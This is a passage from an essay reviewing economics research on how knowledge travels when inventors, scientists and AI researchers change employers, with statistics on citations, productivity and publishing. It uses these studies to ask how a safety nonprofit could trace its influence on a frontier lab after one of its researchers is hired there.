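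An economist who looked only at the years after the move would compare 0.0396 with 0.0061 and credit the whole gap to hiring. But the hiring firms already preferred the recruits' patents before anyone moved, and that earlier preference makes up more than a quarter of the later gap. Difference-in-differences, a comparison of the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one, subtracts it:

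effect = (recruits after − recruits before) − (controls after − controls before)

= (0.0396 − 0.0140) − (0.0061 − 0.0051) = 0.0246 citations a year

The subtraction gives the effect of the move only if both groups of patents would have changed by the same amount without it, though the groups may start at different levels.

For their main estimate, Singh and Agrawal put the same comparison into a regression. In simplified form, it is:

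citations = a + b × after + c × (recruit × after) + effects of age and year

Here "after" equals 1 in the years after the move and 0 before it, and "recruit" equals 1 for a recruit's patent and 0 for a control. Each patent has its own constant, a, which accounts for any permanent difference in its quality or relevance to the hiring firm. The coefficient b is the change that both groups share, for instance because the firm has turned towards that technology, and c is the extra change for recruits' patents. The remaining terms account for how citations of any patent rise and fall as it ages.

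The working paper estimated c at 0.0283, which is 202% of the 0.0140 citations a year that recruits' patents received before the move. In the journal version, which has the same title, Singh and Agrawal (2011) put the rise at about 219%. By either estimate, hiring firms used a recruit's earlier inventions roughly three times as much after the move.

The working paper also reports that hiring firms had begun to cite the recruits' patents slightly more in the two years before the move, so citations to the two groups may already have been diverging. Singh and Agrawal therefore made a stricter set of pairs, which also matched on the inventor's experience and on earlier citations, including those from the hiring firm. The early rise disappeared, and the estimate hardly changed, at 0.0296. However, they could match only 2,543 of the recruits' 3,976 patents, and the unmatched ones tended to be those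 that the hiring firms had cited most before the move.

Even strict matching cannot separate the effect of hiring someone from the effect of another change made at the same time. Suppose a lab decides to build monitors, and in the same month hires Ines to help and starts reading her nonprofit's papers. Its citations of her work would jump when she arrived, but some of that increase would have happened without her. For this reason, Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas, rather than causes it. They also warn that the estimate applies only to people whom firms chose to hire. If firms pursue the inventors whose ideas they value most, hiring the next candidate on their list would have a smaller effect.

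The patents were already public, so hiring the inventor did not give the firm access to the text. She may instead have supplied skill that the patent left out, as the visitors to working lasers did, or she may only have drawn attention to an invention that nobody at the firm had noticed. Citations can't show which happened. The difference matters for an attribution study because a nonprofit could get the same attention with a good talk.

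### The recruit's own reuse and her colleagues' learning

Much of the increase came from the recruit citing herself. Using the stricter pairs, Singh and Agrawal recalculated the effect without citations from patents on which the recruit was an inventor, and it fell from 0.0296 to 0.0161. When they also excluded patents by people who had previously invented something with her, it fell to 0.0095. About 46% of the extra citations therefore came from the recruit, 22% from her previous collaborators and 32% from everybody else at the firm. Singh and Agrawal also attribute almost half of the increase to the recruit in the abstract of the published version.

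Her share of the effect depends somewhat on the sample. In the simple averages for the larger set of pairs, removing her self-citations cuts the effect from 0.0246 to 0.0100, so her share there was closer to 60%.

Economists call it learning by hiring when an organisation gains knowledge from a recruit beyond the recruit's own output. The first 46 citations aren't evidence of this, because they show only that the firm hired someone who carried on with her work. Similarly, the lab has learned from Ines if a colleague builds a monitor while she is on leave, but not if she builds three more herself and nobody else there can build one.

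A firm that depends on one person's knowledge loses it if she resigns, so she can ask for a higher salary. Singh and Agrawal conclude that the recruit, rather than the firm, may collect much of the value of her ideas. They quote Herbert Simon's advice to be careful with talk of an organisation "knowing" something, and to ask which people have learned it and what they will leave behind when they go.

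The recruit's role barely shrank over time, although the researchers had expected it to shrink quickly as her colleagues picked up her ideas. Just after she arrived, she accounted for about half of the increase in the firm's citations of her earlier patents, and eight years later she was still making more than a third of those citations. This suggests that sharing an office does not automatically spread what someone knows. It may also be sensible, since teaching takes time and it can be cheaper for a firm to let the one person who understands an invention keep developing it.

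Her share of the citations is probably larger than her share of the use, because people readily remember and cite their own work. And if she files a patent with five new colleagues who are using her idea for the first time, the patent counts entirely as her own reuse, even though five people have learned from her. The finding therefore supports the claim that learning by hiring is narrower than the total suggests, but 46% is not an exact measure of how much of the use was hers alone.

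The method may also miss some learning. After the move, hiring firms cited the control patents more as well, by 0.0092 a year in the stricter sample, and part of that rise came from patents on which the recruit was an inventor. Singh and Agrawal tentatively suggest that a recruit improves the firm's absorptive capacity for her whole field, so the firm uses more of other people's inventions too. If so, the difference-in-differences formula subtracts a real benefit of the move, because it treats any rise in citations of the controls as one that would have happened anyway.

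What a nonprofit can claim to a funder depends on who uses its ideas after a researcher moves to a lab. If a former staff member does good work there but none of her colleagues take up her methods, the nonprofit has helped train a researcher. It can claim to have changed how the lab works only if people who never worked at the nonprofit now use what she brought. Excluding self-citations, as is usual, would count only this second kind of influence.

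### Eminent life scientists who changed institutions

Azoulay and colleagues studied both the places scientists left and the places they moved to, using a sample of 9,483 elite academic life scientists in the United States. Scientists counted as elite if they had unusually large grants, many citations or patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences, or a prestigious early-career award. Of these scientists, 2,894 moved to another academic institution at least 50 miles away between 1975 and 2004. The economists traced careers through CVs, biographies and obituaries, so they could date moves much better than they could have from patent records.

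Most of their analysis covers articles and patents from before the move. A better laboratory at the new institution might improve a scientist's later work, but not an article already in print. They paired each article with one by a scientist who had not moved, matching on journal, year, and approximate number of authors and citation history. They excluded self-citations, so their results, unlike the total in *Recruiting for Ideas*, include no citations by the movers themselves.

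They then counted citations from within 25 miles of the old institution and from within 25 miles of the new one. For scientists who stayed, they used a random distant location in place of the new one. The table gives the change in citations per year after a move, relative to the matched article or patent.

| Citations counted | Near the old institution | Near the new institution |
|---|---|---|
| Articles citing the mover's articles | +0.026 (could be zero) | +0.069 |
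| Patents citing the mover's articles | −0.026 | +0.007 (could be zero) |
| Patents citing the mover's patents | −0.121 | +0.041 |

After a scientist moved, academics near her old institution cited her articles about as often as before. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that academics can absorb knowledge without its author nearby. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those academics had already had years of contact with her and could have learned from her whatever the articles left out. Their continued citations therefore don't show that they could have got the knowledge from the articles alone. Azoulay and colleagues also mention that scientists may cite a well-known colleague partly out of ceremony, in which case the citations would continue whether or not anyone was using the work.

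Academics near the new institution cited a scientist's old articles more after she arrived, although they could have read them before. By the end of the period, the movers' old articles had collected more than twice as many citations there as the stayers' articles had in their randomly chosen locations. But citations at the destination started to rise two years before the move, probably because people who know a scientist's work are more likely to offer her a job.

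The rise at the destination was clearest for articles on which the mover was first or last author. In the life sciences, these positions usually go to the person who did the experiments and the head of the laboratory. The effect was smaller, and could have been zero, for articles that listed the mover in the middle, where authors have often contributed little. We would expect this difference if the mover was telling new colleagues about research she knew well.

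More surprisingly, the effect was larger for recent articles, although one might expect easy internet access to make the author's presence matter less. Articles from 1995 to 2003 gained 0.164 citations a year at the destination, compared with 0.046 for those from 1975 to 1994. Azoulay and colleagues advise caution, since other things changed over the same years. But the result is evidence against assuming that knowledge in machine learning no longer needs people to carry it just because nearly every paper is free to read online.

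Companies make more than 80% of the citations in patents but fewer than 4% of those in articles, so patent citations give some idea of how industry responded. After scientists moved, inventors near their old institution cited their patents less, by about 12 citations a year for every hundred patents, and the gap showed no sign of closing after ten years. In an earlier version of the study, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2011) suggested that knowledge may need more face-to-face contact to reach industry than to reach other academics. A firm may need long conversations with a scientist to turn her results into a product, and those conversations stop when she moves away.

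The timing makes this less certain. The decline seems to have begun nearly four years before the move, although the early decline was small and imprecisely estimated. Perhaps local firms had already lost interest in the scientist's work, and she left because of that. The patent results also come from only 426 scientists, compared with 2,106 for the articles.

Frontier labs may not behave like the companies in this study. Many of their staff trained as academic researchers and follow the same literature as their former colleagues. The labs are probably better than most biomedical firms at using a published method whose inventor works elsewhere, so they would have less need to hire someone for a well-documented method.

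### What flows back to the place a mover left

Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) looked for knowledge flowing back to the places that inventors had left. They examined American patents from 1989 and 1990 by inventors who had previously patented somewhere else. Azoulay and colleagues report that these patents received 50% more citations from the inventor's former location than they would have if the inventor had never lived there. People there no longer ran into the inventor at work, so Agrawal and his colleagues attributed the extra citations to lasting social ties, such as friendships.

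Azoulay and colleagues, by contrast, found that the articles elite scientists wrote after moving received slightly fewer citations from the old location than the matched articles did. But they compared movers with scientists who had not moved, while Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale compared them with people who had never lived in the old location. Both results make sense if old contacts preserve some but not all of the flow of ideas. A scientist may also have left because her research was moving away from her neighbours' interests, which would lower the citations without any loss of contact.

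Neither comparison isolates the former employer, because anyone in the area could have made the citations. For firms, Singh and Agrawal cite Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), among others, for the idea that a departed inventor's ties can give her old employer better access to outside ideas. They add that the old employer may also gain if she promotes her earlier patents at her new firm, because this makes them more valuable to license or sell.

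A study that uses citations to detect ideas flowing back to a safety nonprofit from a lab that hired one of its researchers would have to distinguish between organisations, not just places, because a researcher who leaves a nonprofit in Berkeley for a lab in San Francisco moves only a few miles.

### Movers without a citation trail

All these studies require movers to have earlier work to cite and their new employers to publish or patent afterwards. Singh and Agrawal can see only inventors who patent both before and after they move, which they note could bias the result in either direction. Their data leave out recruits who transfer a lot of knowledge by managing and teaching but never patent again, as well as recruits who stop patenting because their knowledge is out of date and so transfer nothing.

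Azoulay and colleagues' study of life scientists excluded those who left universities for jobs in industry, as well as those who moved abroad. Its results for industry therefore come entirely from companies that had an academic nearby, not from companies that hired one. The scientists who joined companies would have been the study's closest equivalent to safety researchers who join frontier labs.

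Ines, the inventor of the imaginary monitor, would appear in such a study only if her nonprofit published the recipe and the lab later published an article. An economist could then count the lab's citations of her paper before and after she arrived. The economist would miss her if the nonprofit published nothing for the lab to cite, or if the lab kept the monitor in an internal document. If the lab published less after hiring her, it might even seem to have lost interest in her work, because it would be citing less of everything.

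These gaps matter more for AI safety than for semiconductors or medicine, because so much of the field's knowledge never gets into a paper or patent. The small number of moves is another obstacle. Singh and Agrawal needed thousands of patents because about 98% of their yearly counts of one firm's citations to one patent were zero. Machine-learning papers collect citations faster than patents do, but far fewer people have moved between safety groups and frontier labs than between industrial firms. A matched study of these moves could probably detect a tripling of citations like the one among inventors, but it might not have enough data to show reliably how much of the increase came from the recruit and how much from her colleagues.

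## Effects of moves measured without citations

Citation studies miss recruits whose knowledge never gets into a patent or paper. But if a recruit knows something useful, her new employer should benefit in other ways economists can measure, such as higher output or more inventions. Several countries keep yearly records linking workers to their employers, and economists have combined these with company accounts and patent files to see how firms change after they hire. They have also studied scientists who had to move because of politics, since nobody had picked them for a job.

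### Firms that hire from more productive firms

Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012), in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, found that Danish manufacturers became more productive a year after hiring people from more productive firms. The gain was equivalent to 0.35% a year for an average firm. The records cover about 668,000 job changers from 1995 to 2007, according to a World Bank blog post about the study, *The impact of hiring workers from more productive firms*. The gains lasted four years on average and were twice as large when the recruit came from the same sector. Recruits from less productive firms made no difference to productivity.

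A firm that is already improving may find it easier to attract people from good firms, in which case the improvement explains the hiring. Stoyanov and Zubanov therefore adjusted for each firm's productivity in up to five earlier years, and for investment, since managers who expect a good year tend to buy equipment for it.

The two economists showed how much such corrections matter in a working paper, *Productivity Gains from Worker Mobility and their Distribution between Workers and Firms* (2012). In simplified form, they estimated:

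gain in productivity = c × average productivity gap × recruits' share of the workforce

The gap is the difference in productivity between the recruits' old firms and the new one, counting only recruits from more productive firms. An ordinary regression estimated c at 0.244, but the preferred method, which corrects for good years, gave 0.169. With the lower estimate, a firm that got 10% of its workforce from firms 10% more productive would produce about 0.17% more from the same inputs, rather than 0.24%. Nearly a third of the apparent effect seems to come from firms that were doing well anyway. The correction may go too far, because managers who notice what the recruits have brought may invest more. A calculation that avoids this problem gives 0.197.

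Recruits from less productive firms did not lower their new employers' productivity, which counts against another explanation, that people from productive firms are simply better workers. Stoyanov and Zubanov also adjusted for education, experience and occupation, and used past wages to estimate abilities that the records don't describe. This is fairly good evidence that people carry something they got from their old firm, although managers who hire from a weak firm may pick its strongest staff, which would hide some of the harm.

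The data do not show whether the recruits' colleagues learned anything. If the whole gain came from the recruits' own work, they were about 15% more productive than similar colleagues. If everyone at the firm learned equally from them, each worker became only about 0.4% more productive. The total gain is the same in both cases. Singh and Agrawal could at least separate a recruit's own citations from her colleagues'. According to the World Bank post, a recruit may also do better just because the new job suits her, for example because somebody there listens to her ideas.

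### Information technology workers

*Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* (Tambe and Hitt, 2014) is the closest of these studies to software research. It estimates that, over two decades, hiring information technology (IT) workers from firms that had invested heavily in IT contributed 20% to 30% as much to American firms' productivity growth as their own IT investment did.

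An earlier conference paper, Tambe and Hitt's *Job Hopping, Knowledge Spillovers, and Regional Returns to Information Technology Investments* (2010), describes the method. Tambe and Hitt took the employment histories that about ten million people had posted or updated on a jobs board in 2007 and matched the IT workers' employers to publicly listed companies. Brookings' *Job hopping driver of regional tech growth* puts the sample at several hundred thousand IT workers, up to one-sixth of the country's IT workforce. People who post on a jobs board change jobs more often than most, but job changers were the people Tambe and Hitt wanted to study.

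Researchers measured a firm's IT intensity as the share of its staff who worked in IT. For each firm, they added up the IT intensity of every company that had supplied at least 5% of its new IT workers. Firms with a higher total produced more from the same capital, labour and IT staff. The relationship held when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between well-run and badly run firms.

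A boom that affects a group of firms could still be mistaken for an effect of hiring. Suppose online retail grows quickly. Online retailers employ many IT workers, hire them from each other, and all see their sales rise, so it looks as if the hiring raised productivity. In the conference paper, Tambe and Hitt thought this unlikely to matter much, because the boom would have to spread along the same paths as the job moves. That isn't very reassuring, because workers often move between firms in the same business. The 2014 article has a better answer. It found the effect for IT workers but not for people in other occupations, whereas a general boom should produce the same pattern for accountants and sales staff.

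The measure depends on where a firm's recruits come from, not how many there are. A firm that hires two programmers from a company gets the same score as one that hires two hundred, if that company supplies the same share of each firm's new IT staff. The estimate is therefore little help in judging what one extra hire is worth, which is usually the question in studies of a particular researcher's move.

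Firms that spent more on IT gained more from what their recruits had learned elsewhere, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity predicts. Wu, Jin and Hitt (2018), in *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?*, found that firms became substantially more productive by hiring IT workers from a diverse network of firms, but benefited little from hiring other staff this way. If alignment research is similar, a lab may learn more by hiring from several safety groups that rarely work together than by repeatedly hiring from one.

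### New patents in Sweden

Patent applications measure new ideas more directly than productivity does. In *Does Labour Mobility Foster Innovation?*, Braunerhjelm, Ding and Thulin (2015) followed 21,662 Swedish firms from 2001 to 2008, during which the firms filed 32,742 applications. They defined research workers as people with professional jobs and degrees in science, technology, agriculture or health. They then tested whether a firm applied for more patents after research workers joined or left, and whether it mattered if the firm they came from or went to had patents.

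The table converts their coefficients into the estimated change in a firm's patent applications when each group makes up 1% of its workforce. The average firm had about 80 employees, so 1% is roughly one person.

| Research workers who | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Joined from a patenting firm | +3.7% | +4.0% |
| Joined from another firm | +0.5% (could be zero) | +1.1% |
| Left for a patenting firm | +0.7% (weak evidence) | +2.1% |
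| Left for another firm | −1.1% (weak evidence) | 0.0% |

Firms gained most from hiring people who had worked at patenting firms. After two years, they also seemed to gain about half as much when an employee left for a patenting firm. Braunerhjelm and colleagues suggest that leavers keep in touch with their old colleagues but need time to learn what their new employer knows. This is the best evidence so far that knowledge flows back to the former employer itself, rather than to its neighbourhood.

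The comparison holds the size of the workforce and the mix of staff constant, so it leaves out what a firm loses by having one researcher fewer. It therefore doesn't show that a firm benefits overall when its researchers leave. The loss may be minor at a company with hundreds of engineers, but a nonprofit with 20 staff could lose the only person who understands its main method. Braunerhjelm and colleagues found that job moves in both directions helped large firms more than small ones, at least after one year.

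They also admit that cause and effect could run the other way, and deal with this mainly by counting patents one or two years after the move. The delay rules out firms having hired people because of those patents. However, a firm that plans a new research programme will hire first and patent later, even if the recruits teach it nothing. The count also includes patents that the recruits file themselves. The Danish and American studies made more effort to separate the effect of hiring from the effects of whatever else the firm was doing.

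Two other studies help show when hiring raises productivity. *Productivity effects of knowledge transfers through inter-firm labour mobility*, a report by the Swedish government agency Tillväxtanalys, compared firms that recruited from knowledge-intensive companies with firms that recruited elsewhere. The first group became more productive, but apparently only if they already had a certain level of knowledge. *Productivity Effects of Knowledge Transfers through Labour Mobility* (Pöschl and Foster, 2013) looked at whole industries in 12 EU countries. Industries became more productive when workers joined from high-tech and medium-tech industries, but not from low-tech ones.

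Dindaroğlu (2014), in *Scientific Labor Mobility, Market Value, and Knowledge Flows*, studied American manufacturers and found that frequent job changes among scientists and engineers in a firm's state or industry raised the firm's market value if other firms had built up a lot of knowledge in similar technologies. The same turnover lowered its value if there was little outside knowledge to gain. The two effects roughly cancelled out for a firm with access to an average amount of such knowledge.

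### Wages as payment for knowledge

So far, we have assumed that a firm gets nothing when an employee leaves with valuable knowledge, which would make the whole flow of knowledge a spillover. Pakes and Nitzan (1983) argued that the employee may have paid for the knowledge by accepting a lower wage while she was learning.

Suppose an engineer could earn $100,000 in each of the next two years at an ordinary firm. A research company offers her a job that will teach her something worth an extra $30,000 to a rival in the second year. If she is confident of this, she will accept as little as $70,000 in the first year, because she expects to earn $130,000 in the second, either from the rival or from her employer matching its offer. If she moves to the rival, her knowledge goes with her, but there is no spillover, because the rival pays her $30,000 for it and she has already paid the research company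 the same amount through her lower starting salary.

If this prediction is right, pay at research-intensive firms should start low and rise steeply. Møen (2005) tested this with Norwegian data. According to Pöschl and Foster's summary, scientists and engineers at such firms earned less early in their careers and more later. The firms also tended to keep their staff for longer. Dindaroğlu takes Møen's results as evidence that wages reflect at least part of the value of the knowledge people carry, and warns against treating all of that value as a free benefit to the hiring firm.

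Steep pay rises could also occur because employers defer pay to discourage people from leaving, or because research firms attract people who improve quickly wherever they work. Accepting lower pay in exchange for knowledge also requires an engineer to foresee what that knowledge will be worth and to be able to afford the low starting salary. Few people who joined a safety group in 2019 could have predicted what labs would pay for their skills in 2026, so they probably did not accept lower salaries in anticipation of it.

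The Danish figures suggest that hiring firms pay little for what most recruits bring. In the 2012 working paper, Stoyanov and Zubanov estimated that recruits from more productive firms earned only about 1% more than similar colleagues, and that firms kept 80% of the total gain, other workers got 15% and the recruits 5%. In the published version, *The distribution of the gains from spillovers through worker mobility* (2014), the firms' share is about two-thirds and the other workers' about a quarter, which leaves roughly a twelfth for the recruits. The working paper also describes a study by Balsvik (2011), who found that workers with experience at foreign-owned firms were 20% more productive than similar colleagues but earned only 1% to 3% more.

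If recruits get as little for their knowledge as Stoyanov and Zubanov found, they have no reason to accept low wages while acquiring it, and most of the flow is a spillover. AI researchers probably receive a larger share of their knowledge's value in pay, because labs can read their papers and compete openly to hire them. Stoyanov and Zubanov studied everyone who changed jobs in manufacturing, including workers whose knowledge is easy to overlook. A welder may not realise that her old factory's routine is worth anything, and a new employer might not think to ask about it. AI researchers are much more like the people Møen studied, who were technical staff at firms that do a lot of research. When an engineer at such a firm has spent three years on a secret project, both she and the firm's rivals know that her knowledge is valuable.

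Wage contracts also affect how many firms innovate. Heggedal, Moen and Preugschat, in *Productivity Spillovers Through Labor Mobility*, modeled firms that can either innovate or imitate by hiring from one that already has. If innovating firms can commit to long-term wage contracts, the spillovers disappear and firms have the right incentive to innovate. If they can't, too many firms imitate and too few innovate.

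This reasoning applies less neatly to nonprofits. A safety researcher who earns less at a nonprofit than she would at a lab may partly be paying for training, but she may also believe in the mission, or the nonprofit may be unable to afford more. Donors pay for much of her training but receive none of her later salary at a lab. An economist would need to know how much of the pay gap was payment for training to calculate the size of the spillover, but that isn't needed to trace where a lab's method came from, because the nonprofit contributed the same method whether or not the researcher paid to learn it.

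### Forced moves

In all the studies of firms, managers chose whom to hire and workers chose where to go. Political upheavals are useful to economists because they make scientists move for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scientists from German universities, and some of the chemists moved to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Like Singh and Agrawal, they used a difference-in-differences comparison, but of fields rather than individual inventions. American patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields.

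Although the émigrés were forced out of their jobs, some chose to go to America, perhaps because American industry already wanted chemists like them. Moser, Voena and Waldinger therefore also predicted the émigrés' fields from those in which Germany had dismissed chemists, and still found a substantial increase. Most of it came from inventors new to the fields rather than from greater productivity among those already there. If this is typical, a study that looks only at people who already worked on a topic could miss most of the influence of a researcher who moves.

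The emigration of many Soviet mathematicians after 1992 had a much less encouraging result. They had spent decades largely cut off from the West and had developed their own strengths. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that Americans whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive and more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the lost output, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the total.

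The two results are compatible. Companies could hire more chemists and file more patents as the field grew, but universities had a limited number of mathematics posts and the leading journals had limited space. The Soviet mathematicians may have taught their American colleagues a great deal while also competing with them for jobs. The fall in the Americans' output shows that the competition outweighed any benefit from the new ideas, but ideas could still have moved.

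Researchers who join a frontier lab may also displace others. If the lab's safety team has a fixed number of posts, hiring Ines means turning down another candidate, who might have brought a different method or built a different monitor. Even if the team grows, a new project may take computing power from an existing one. The benefit of the move is then the value of what the lab did with Ines minus the value of what it would have done with the other candidate or project. That difference could be much smaller than the value of her monitor, or even negative.

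Workplace closures are a milder form of forced move. *Inventors' Coworker Networks and Innovation* (Di Addario, Feng and Serafinelli, 2024) uses Italian closures that put inventors out of work. Firms that employed former coworkers of the displaced inventors hired more of those inventors, and then innovated more. The hiring firm doesn't cause the closure, but it still chooses which displaced inventors to hire. Closures of safety groups, or of safety teams inside labs, might allow a similar comparison, but there have been too few for a reliable estimate.

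### Why none of these designs identifies a method

The studies differ in how well they rule out explanations other than the move.

| Study | Outcome | What the design helps to rule out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoyanov and Zubanov | Productivity of Danish firms | Earlier improvement at the hiring firm; better workers in general | A recruit who suits the new job better |
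| Tambe and Hitt | Productivity of American firms | A boom that affects all occupations | A boom among IT-heavy firms that hire from each other |
| Braunerhjelm and colleagues | Swedish patent applications | Hiring in response to the patents counted | Hiring for research that was already planned |
| Moser, Voena and Waldinger | American patents in chemistry | Employers picking chemists in promising fields | An increase in teachers and researchers, whatever they knew |
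| Borjas and Doran | American mathematicians' output | American departments choosing when to recruit | Competition for posts, which could hide a gain in knowledge |

The studies of forced moves deal best with selection, but they are the least like a lab's decision to hire one person, because they measure how the arrival of many scientists affected a whole field in another country. The studies of firms are closer to that decision but give weaker evidence that the hire caused the improvement.

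Even assigning researchers to labs at random would not show whether the effect of a hire came from the method she brought. Suppose several labs wanted to hire Ines and drew lots for her. The winning lab would differ from the others only by chance, so with enough such draws, an economist could measure the average effect of hiring someone like her. But that effect would combine her method for building the monitor, her warnings about what had failed, her contacts and her ordinary hard work. To find out which of these mattered, someone would have to look at what the lab built, as Collins did with the lasers.

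These outcomes also fit safety work poorly. A monitor like Ines's costs money to run and may slow a product's release, so a lab that adopts one could appear less productive. Patents would not show the monitor if the lab kept it secret. A study of safety researchers would need a different outcome, such as whether a lab began to use a type of test after hiring someone who knew how to do it. Like a citation study, it would still have too few moves to analyze.

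An average across thousands of job changes may also be a bad guide to how any one technique spreads. Dindaroğlu cites Stolpe (2002), which found that the movement of inventors in liquid-crystal displays was unrelated to knowledge flows. Stolpe's explanation was that most of the relevant science could be written down. An alignment method with a clear paper and working code may also spread without researchers changing jobs, even if hiring usually matters a great deal elsewhere.

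## Where AI and safety researchers go, and what they stop publishing

AI researchers change jobs under quite different conditions from inventors, biologists and factory workers, because they can go from a doctoral thesis to a secret project at a large company within months. Economists have recently begun to track AI researchers' careers, and they find that those who join companies publish far less afterwards. Recruits therefore leave less of a written record just when they could start to influence their new colleagues.

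### From universities to companies

Most earlier studies inferred where AI researchers worked from the affiliations on their papers. For example, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) tracked careers this way in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* and concentrated on authors they could observe over five years. Anyone who stopped publishing when they joined a company dropped out of the data.

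*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, using papers only to identify them. Akcigit and colleagues took each author's name and institution, searched for people with that name within 50 miles, and kept the person whose job records showed they had worked at the institution within two years of the paper. From then on, US Census Bureau records gave the researcher's employer and earnings every quarter, whether or not they published again.

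The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over the same period, industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%.

"Industry" in this study means any employer outside higher education. A researcher who left a university for METR would count as having gone into industry, and she would still be in industry if she later moved to Anthropic.

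To estimate how a move changes what someone publishes, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia with researchers who moved from one university to another. Both groups had shown that they were willing to change jobs. In simplified form, they estimated:

papers per year = exp(person's usual level + effects of field, age and year + βₖ × move to industry)

Here k is the number of years since the move, and βₖ measures how far the two groups have diverged since the year before the move. β₃ was −1.04. Since exp(−1.04) − 1 is about −0.65, people who went to industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year three years after the move than if they had followed the same path as the academic movers. The same calculation for patents gives a rise of 530%, but from a low base. The chance of getting at least one patent in a given year rose by six percentage points.

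The comparison is fairly convincing because the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the moves. Some researchers may take company jobs because they are tired of writing papers, in which case the job did not cause the whole decline. That would matter to a university trying to keep its staff, but an investigator tracing these researchers' influence has fewer papers to work from either way.

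Most researchers who move to companies still publish some papers. Their chance of publishing at least one paper in a year fell by 30 percentage points. Akcigit and colleagues call this a one-third reduction, which implies a fall from about 90% to about 60%. Recruits will therefore often still appear in a study based on papers, but the study will cover much less of their work after they join a company.

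AI researchers who went to industry earned 63% more than those who moved within academia, compared with a 23% difference among scientists in general. Stoyanov and Zubanov's Danish recruits earned hardly any premium, so these figures support the idea that AI researchers collect more of the value of what they know. However, companies may be paying for ability rather than for what recruits learned at their last job.

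### Accepted and rejected papers

A publication record can also help someone get a company job. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, matched computer science papers to online professional profiles and followed the careers of about 150,000 authors. They counted Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft as top firms. Three years after finishing their PhDs, about 5% of 2005 graduates were at a top firm and 26% had a tenure-track post, a university job that can become permanent. For 2020 graduates, the shares were 11% and 15%.

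Authors with good publication records may be more able, or keener to work in industry, so Miserocchi and colleagues needed to compare similar people. They used ICLR, a leading AI conference that has made public all its submissions since 2017, including rejected ones, with the referees' scores and the decisions. Three or four referees score each paper from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 means marginal acceptance. The conference accepted more than 80% of papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5, but papers in between could be accepted or rejected. Miserocchi and colleagues also cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which 60% of accepted papers failed a second review under a different editor.

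They took people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and had not been at a top firm the year before. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the careers of accepted and rejected authors. Since the accepted papers were better on average, they gave more weight to rejected authors who had come close. If p is an author's estimated chance of acceptance, based on the referees' scores and the author's age, education and career so far, each rejected author gets a weight of:

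p / (1 − p)

Each accepted author gets a weight of 1. A rejected author who had a 75% chance of acceptance gets a weight of 3, and one who had a 10% chance gets a weight of 1/9. In their preferred version, Miserocchi and colleagues chose the weights so that the two groups had exactly the same average for each characteristic.

An accepted paper raised an author's chance of working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points by the third year. After the weighting, accepted papers still scored slightly higher, by 0.38 points on average. This difference in quality could explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it, since the estimate was smaller before the weighting, when the gap was about 2 points.

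Having a paper accepted at ICLR makes an author more likely to end up at a top firm, even though acceptance doesn't change what she knows. We would expect this from Arrow's argument that information is hard to buy. A nonprofit's paper can therefore influence a lab by getting its author a job there, even if nobody at the lab uses the method it describes. The paper and its author will also often reach a lab at about the same time, which makes it harder to tell which of them mattered.

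### How much less movers publish

To study publishing after a move, Miserocchi and colleagues used a separate, weaker comparison between researchers whose first move was to a top firm and those whose first move was to a tenure-track post. After five years, those at top firms were publishing about 57% fewer papers a year, relative to the tenure-track group. Their AI papers fell by 46% and their papers in other areas of computer science by 65%.

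| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of job histories | Official employment records | Online profiles |
| Destination | Any employer outside higher education | Six large technology companies |
| Comparison group | People moving between universities | People taking tenure-track posts |
| Years after the move | 3 | 5 |
| Change in papers per year | −65% | −57% |

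Both studies found a large fall in publishing, although they used different records and comparison groups. The second figure is less certain because the researchers who joined top firms had been increasing their output unusually fast before they moved. Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that moves to top firms remove about 1,050 AI papers a year from the public record, but warn that this earlier growth means the true number could be higher or lower. Professors' names also go on their students' papers, so the tenure-track group probably gained some papers just by taking on students.

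Researchers who move to industry are often those whose work others were following. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model, based on nearly seven million papers, of how likely researchers are to move to industry in the following year. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move than researchers ten years in with an average number of citations.

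The evidence on the quality of what movers still publish is more mixed. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Roman Jurowetzki and three colleagues, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people at top firms became less likely to publish anything that others cited, but relatively more likely to publish AI papers in the top tenth for citations. These results may differ because the two studies used different measures and comparisons. Companies also choose which results to release, so published papers are a poor guide to how a recruit's research has changed.

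### What the fall does to a citation study

Suppose Ines wrote three papers a year at her nonprofit and, after a 65% fall, writes about one a year at the lab. If papers appear at random intervals, the chance that she publishes nothing in a given year is:

exp(−papers per year)

This gives 5% at the nonprofit and 35% at the lab. An investigator who dated her move by her first paper with the lab's name on it would be nearly a year late on average, even ignoring the time it takes to publish. An investigator who looked only at her first year there would have about a one in three chance of missing the move.

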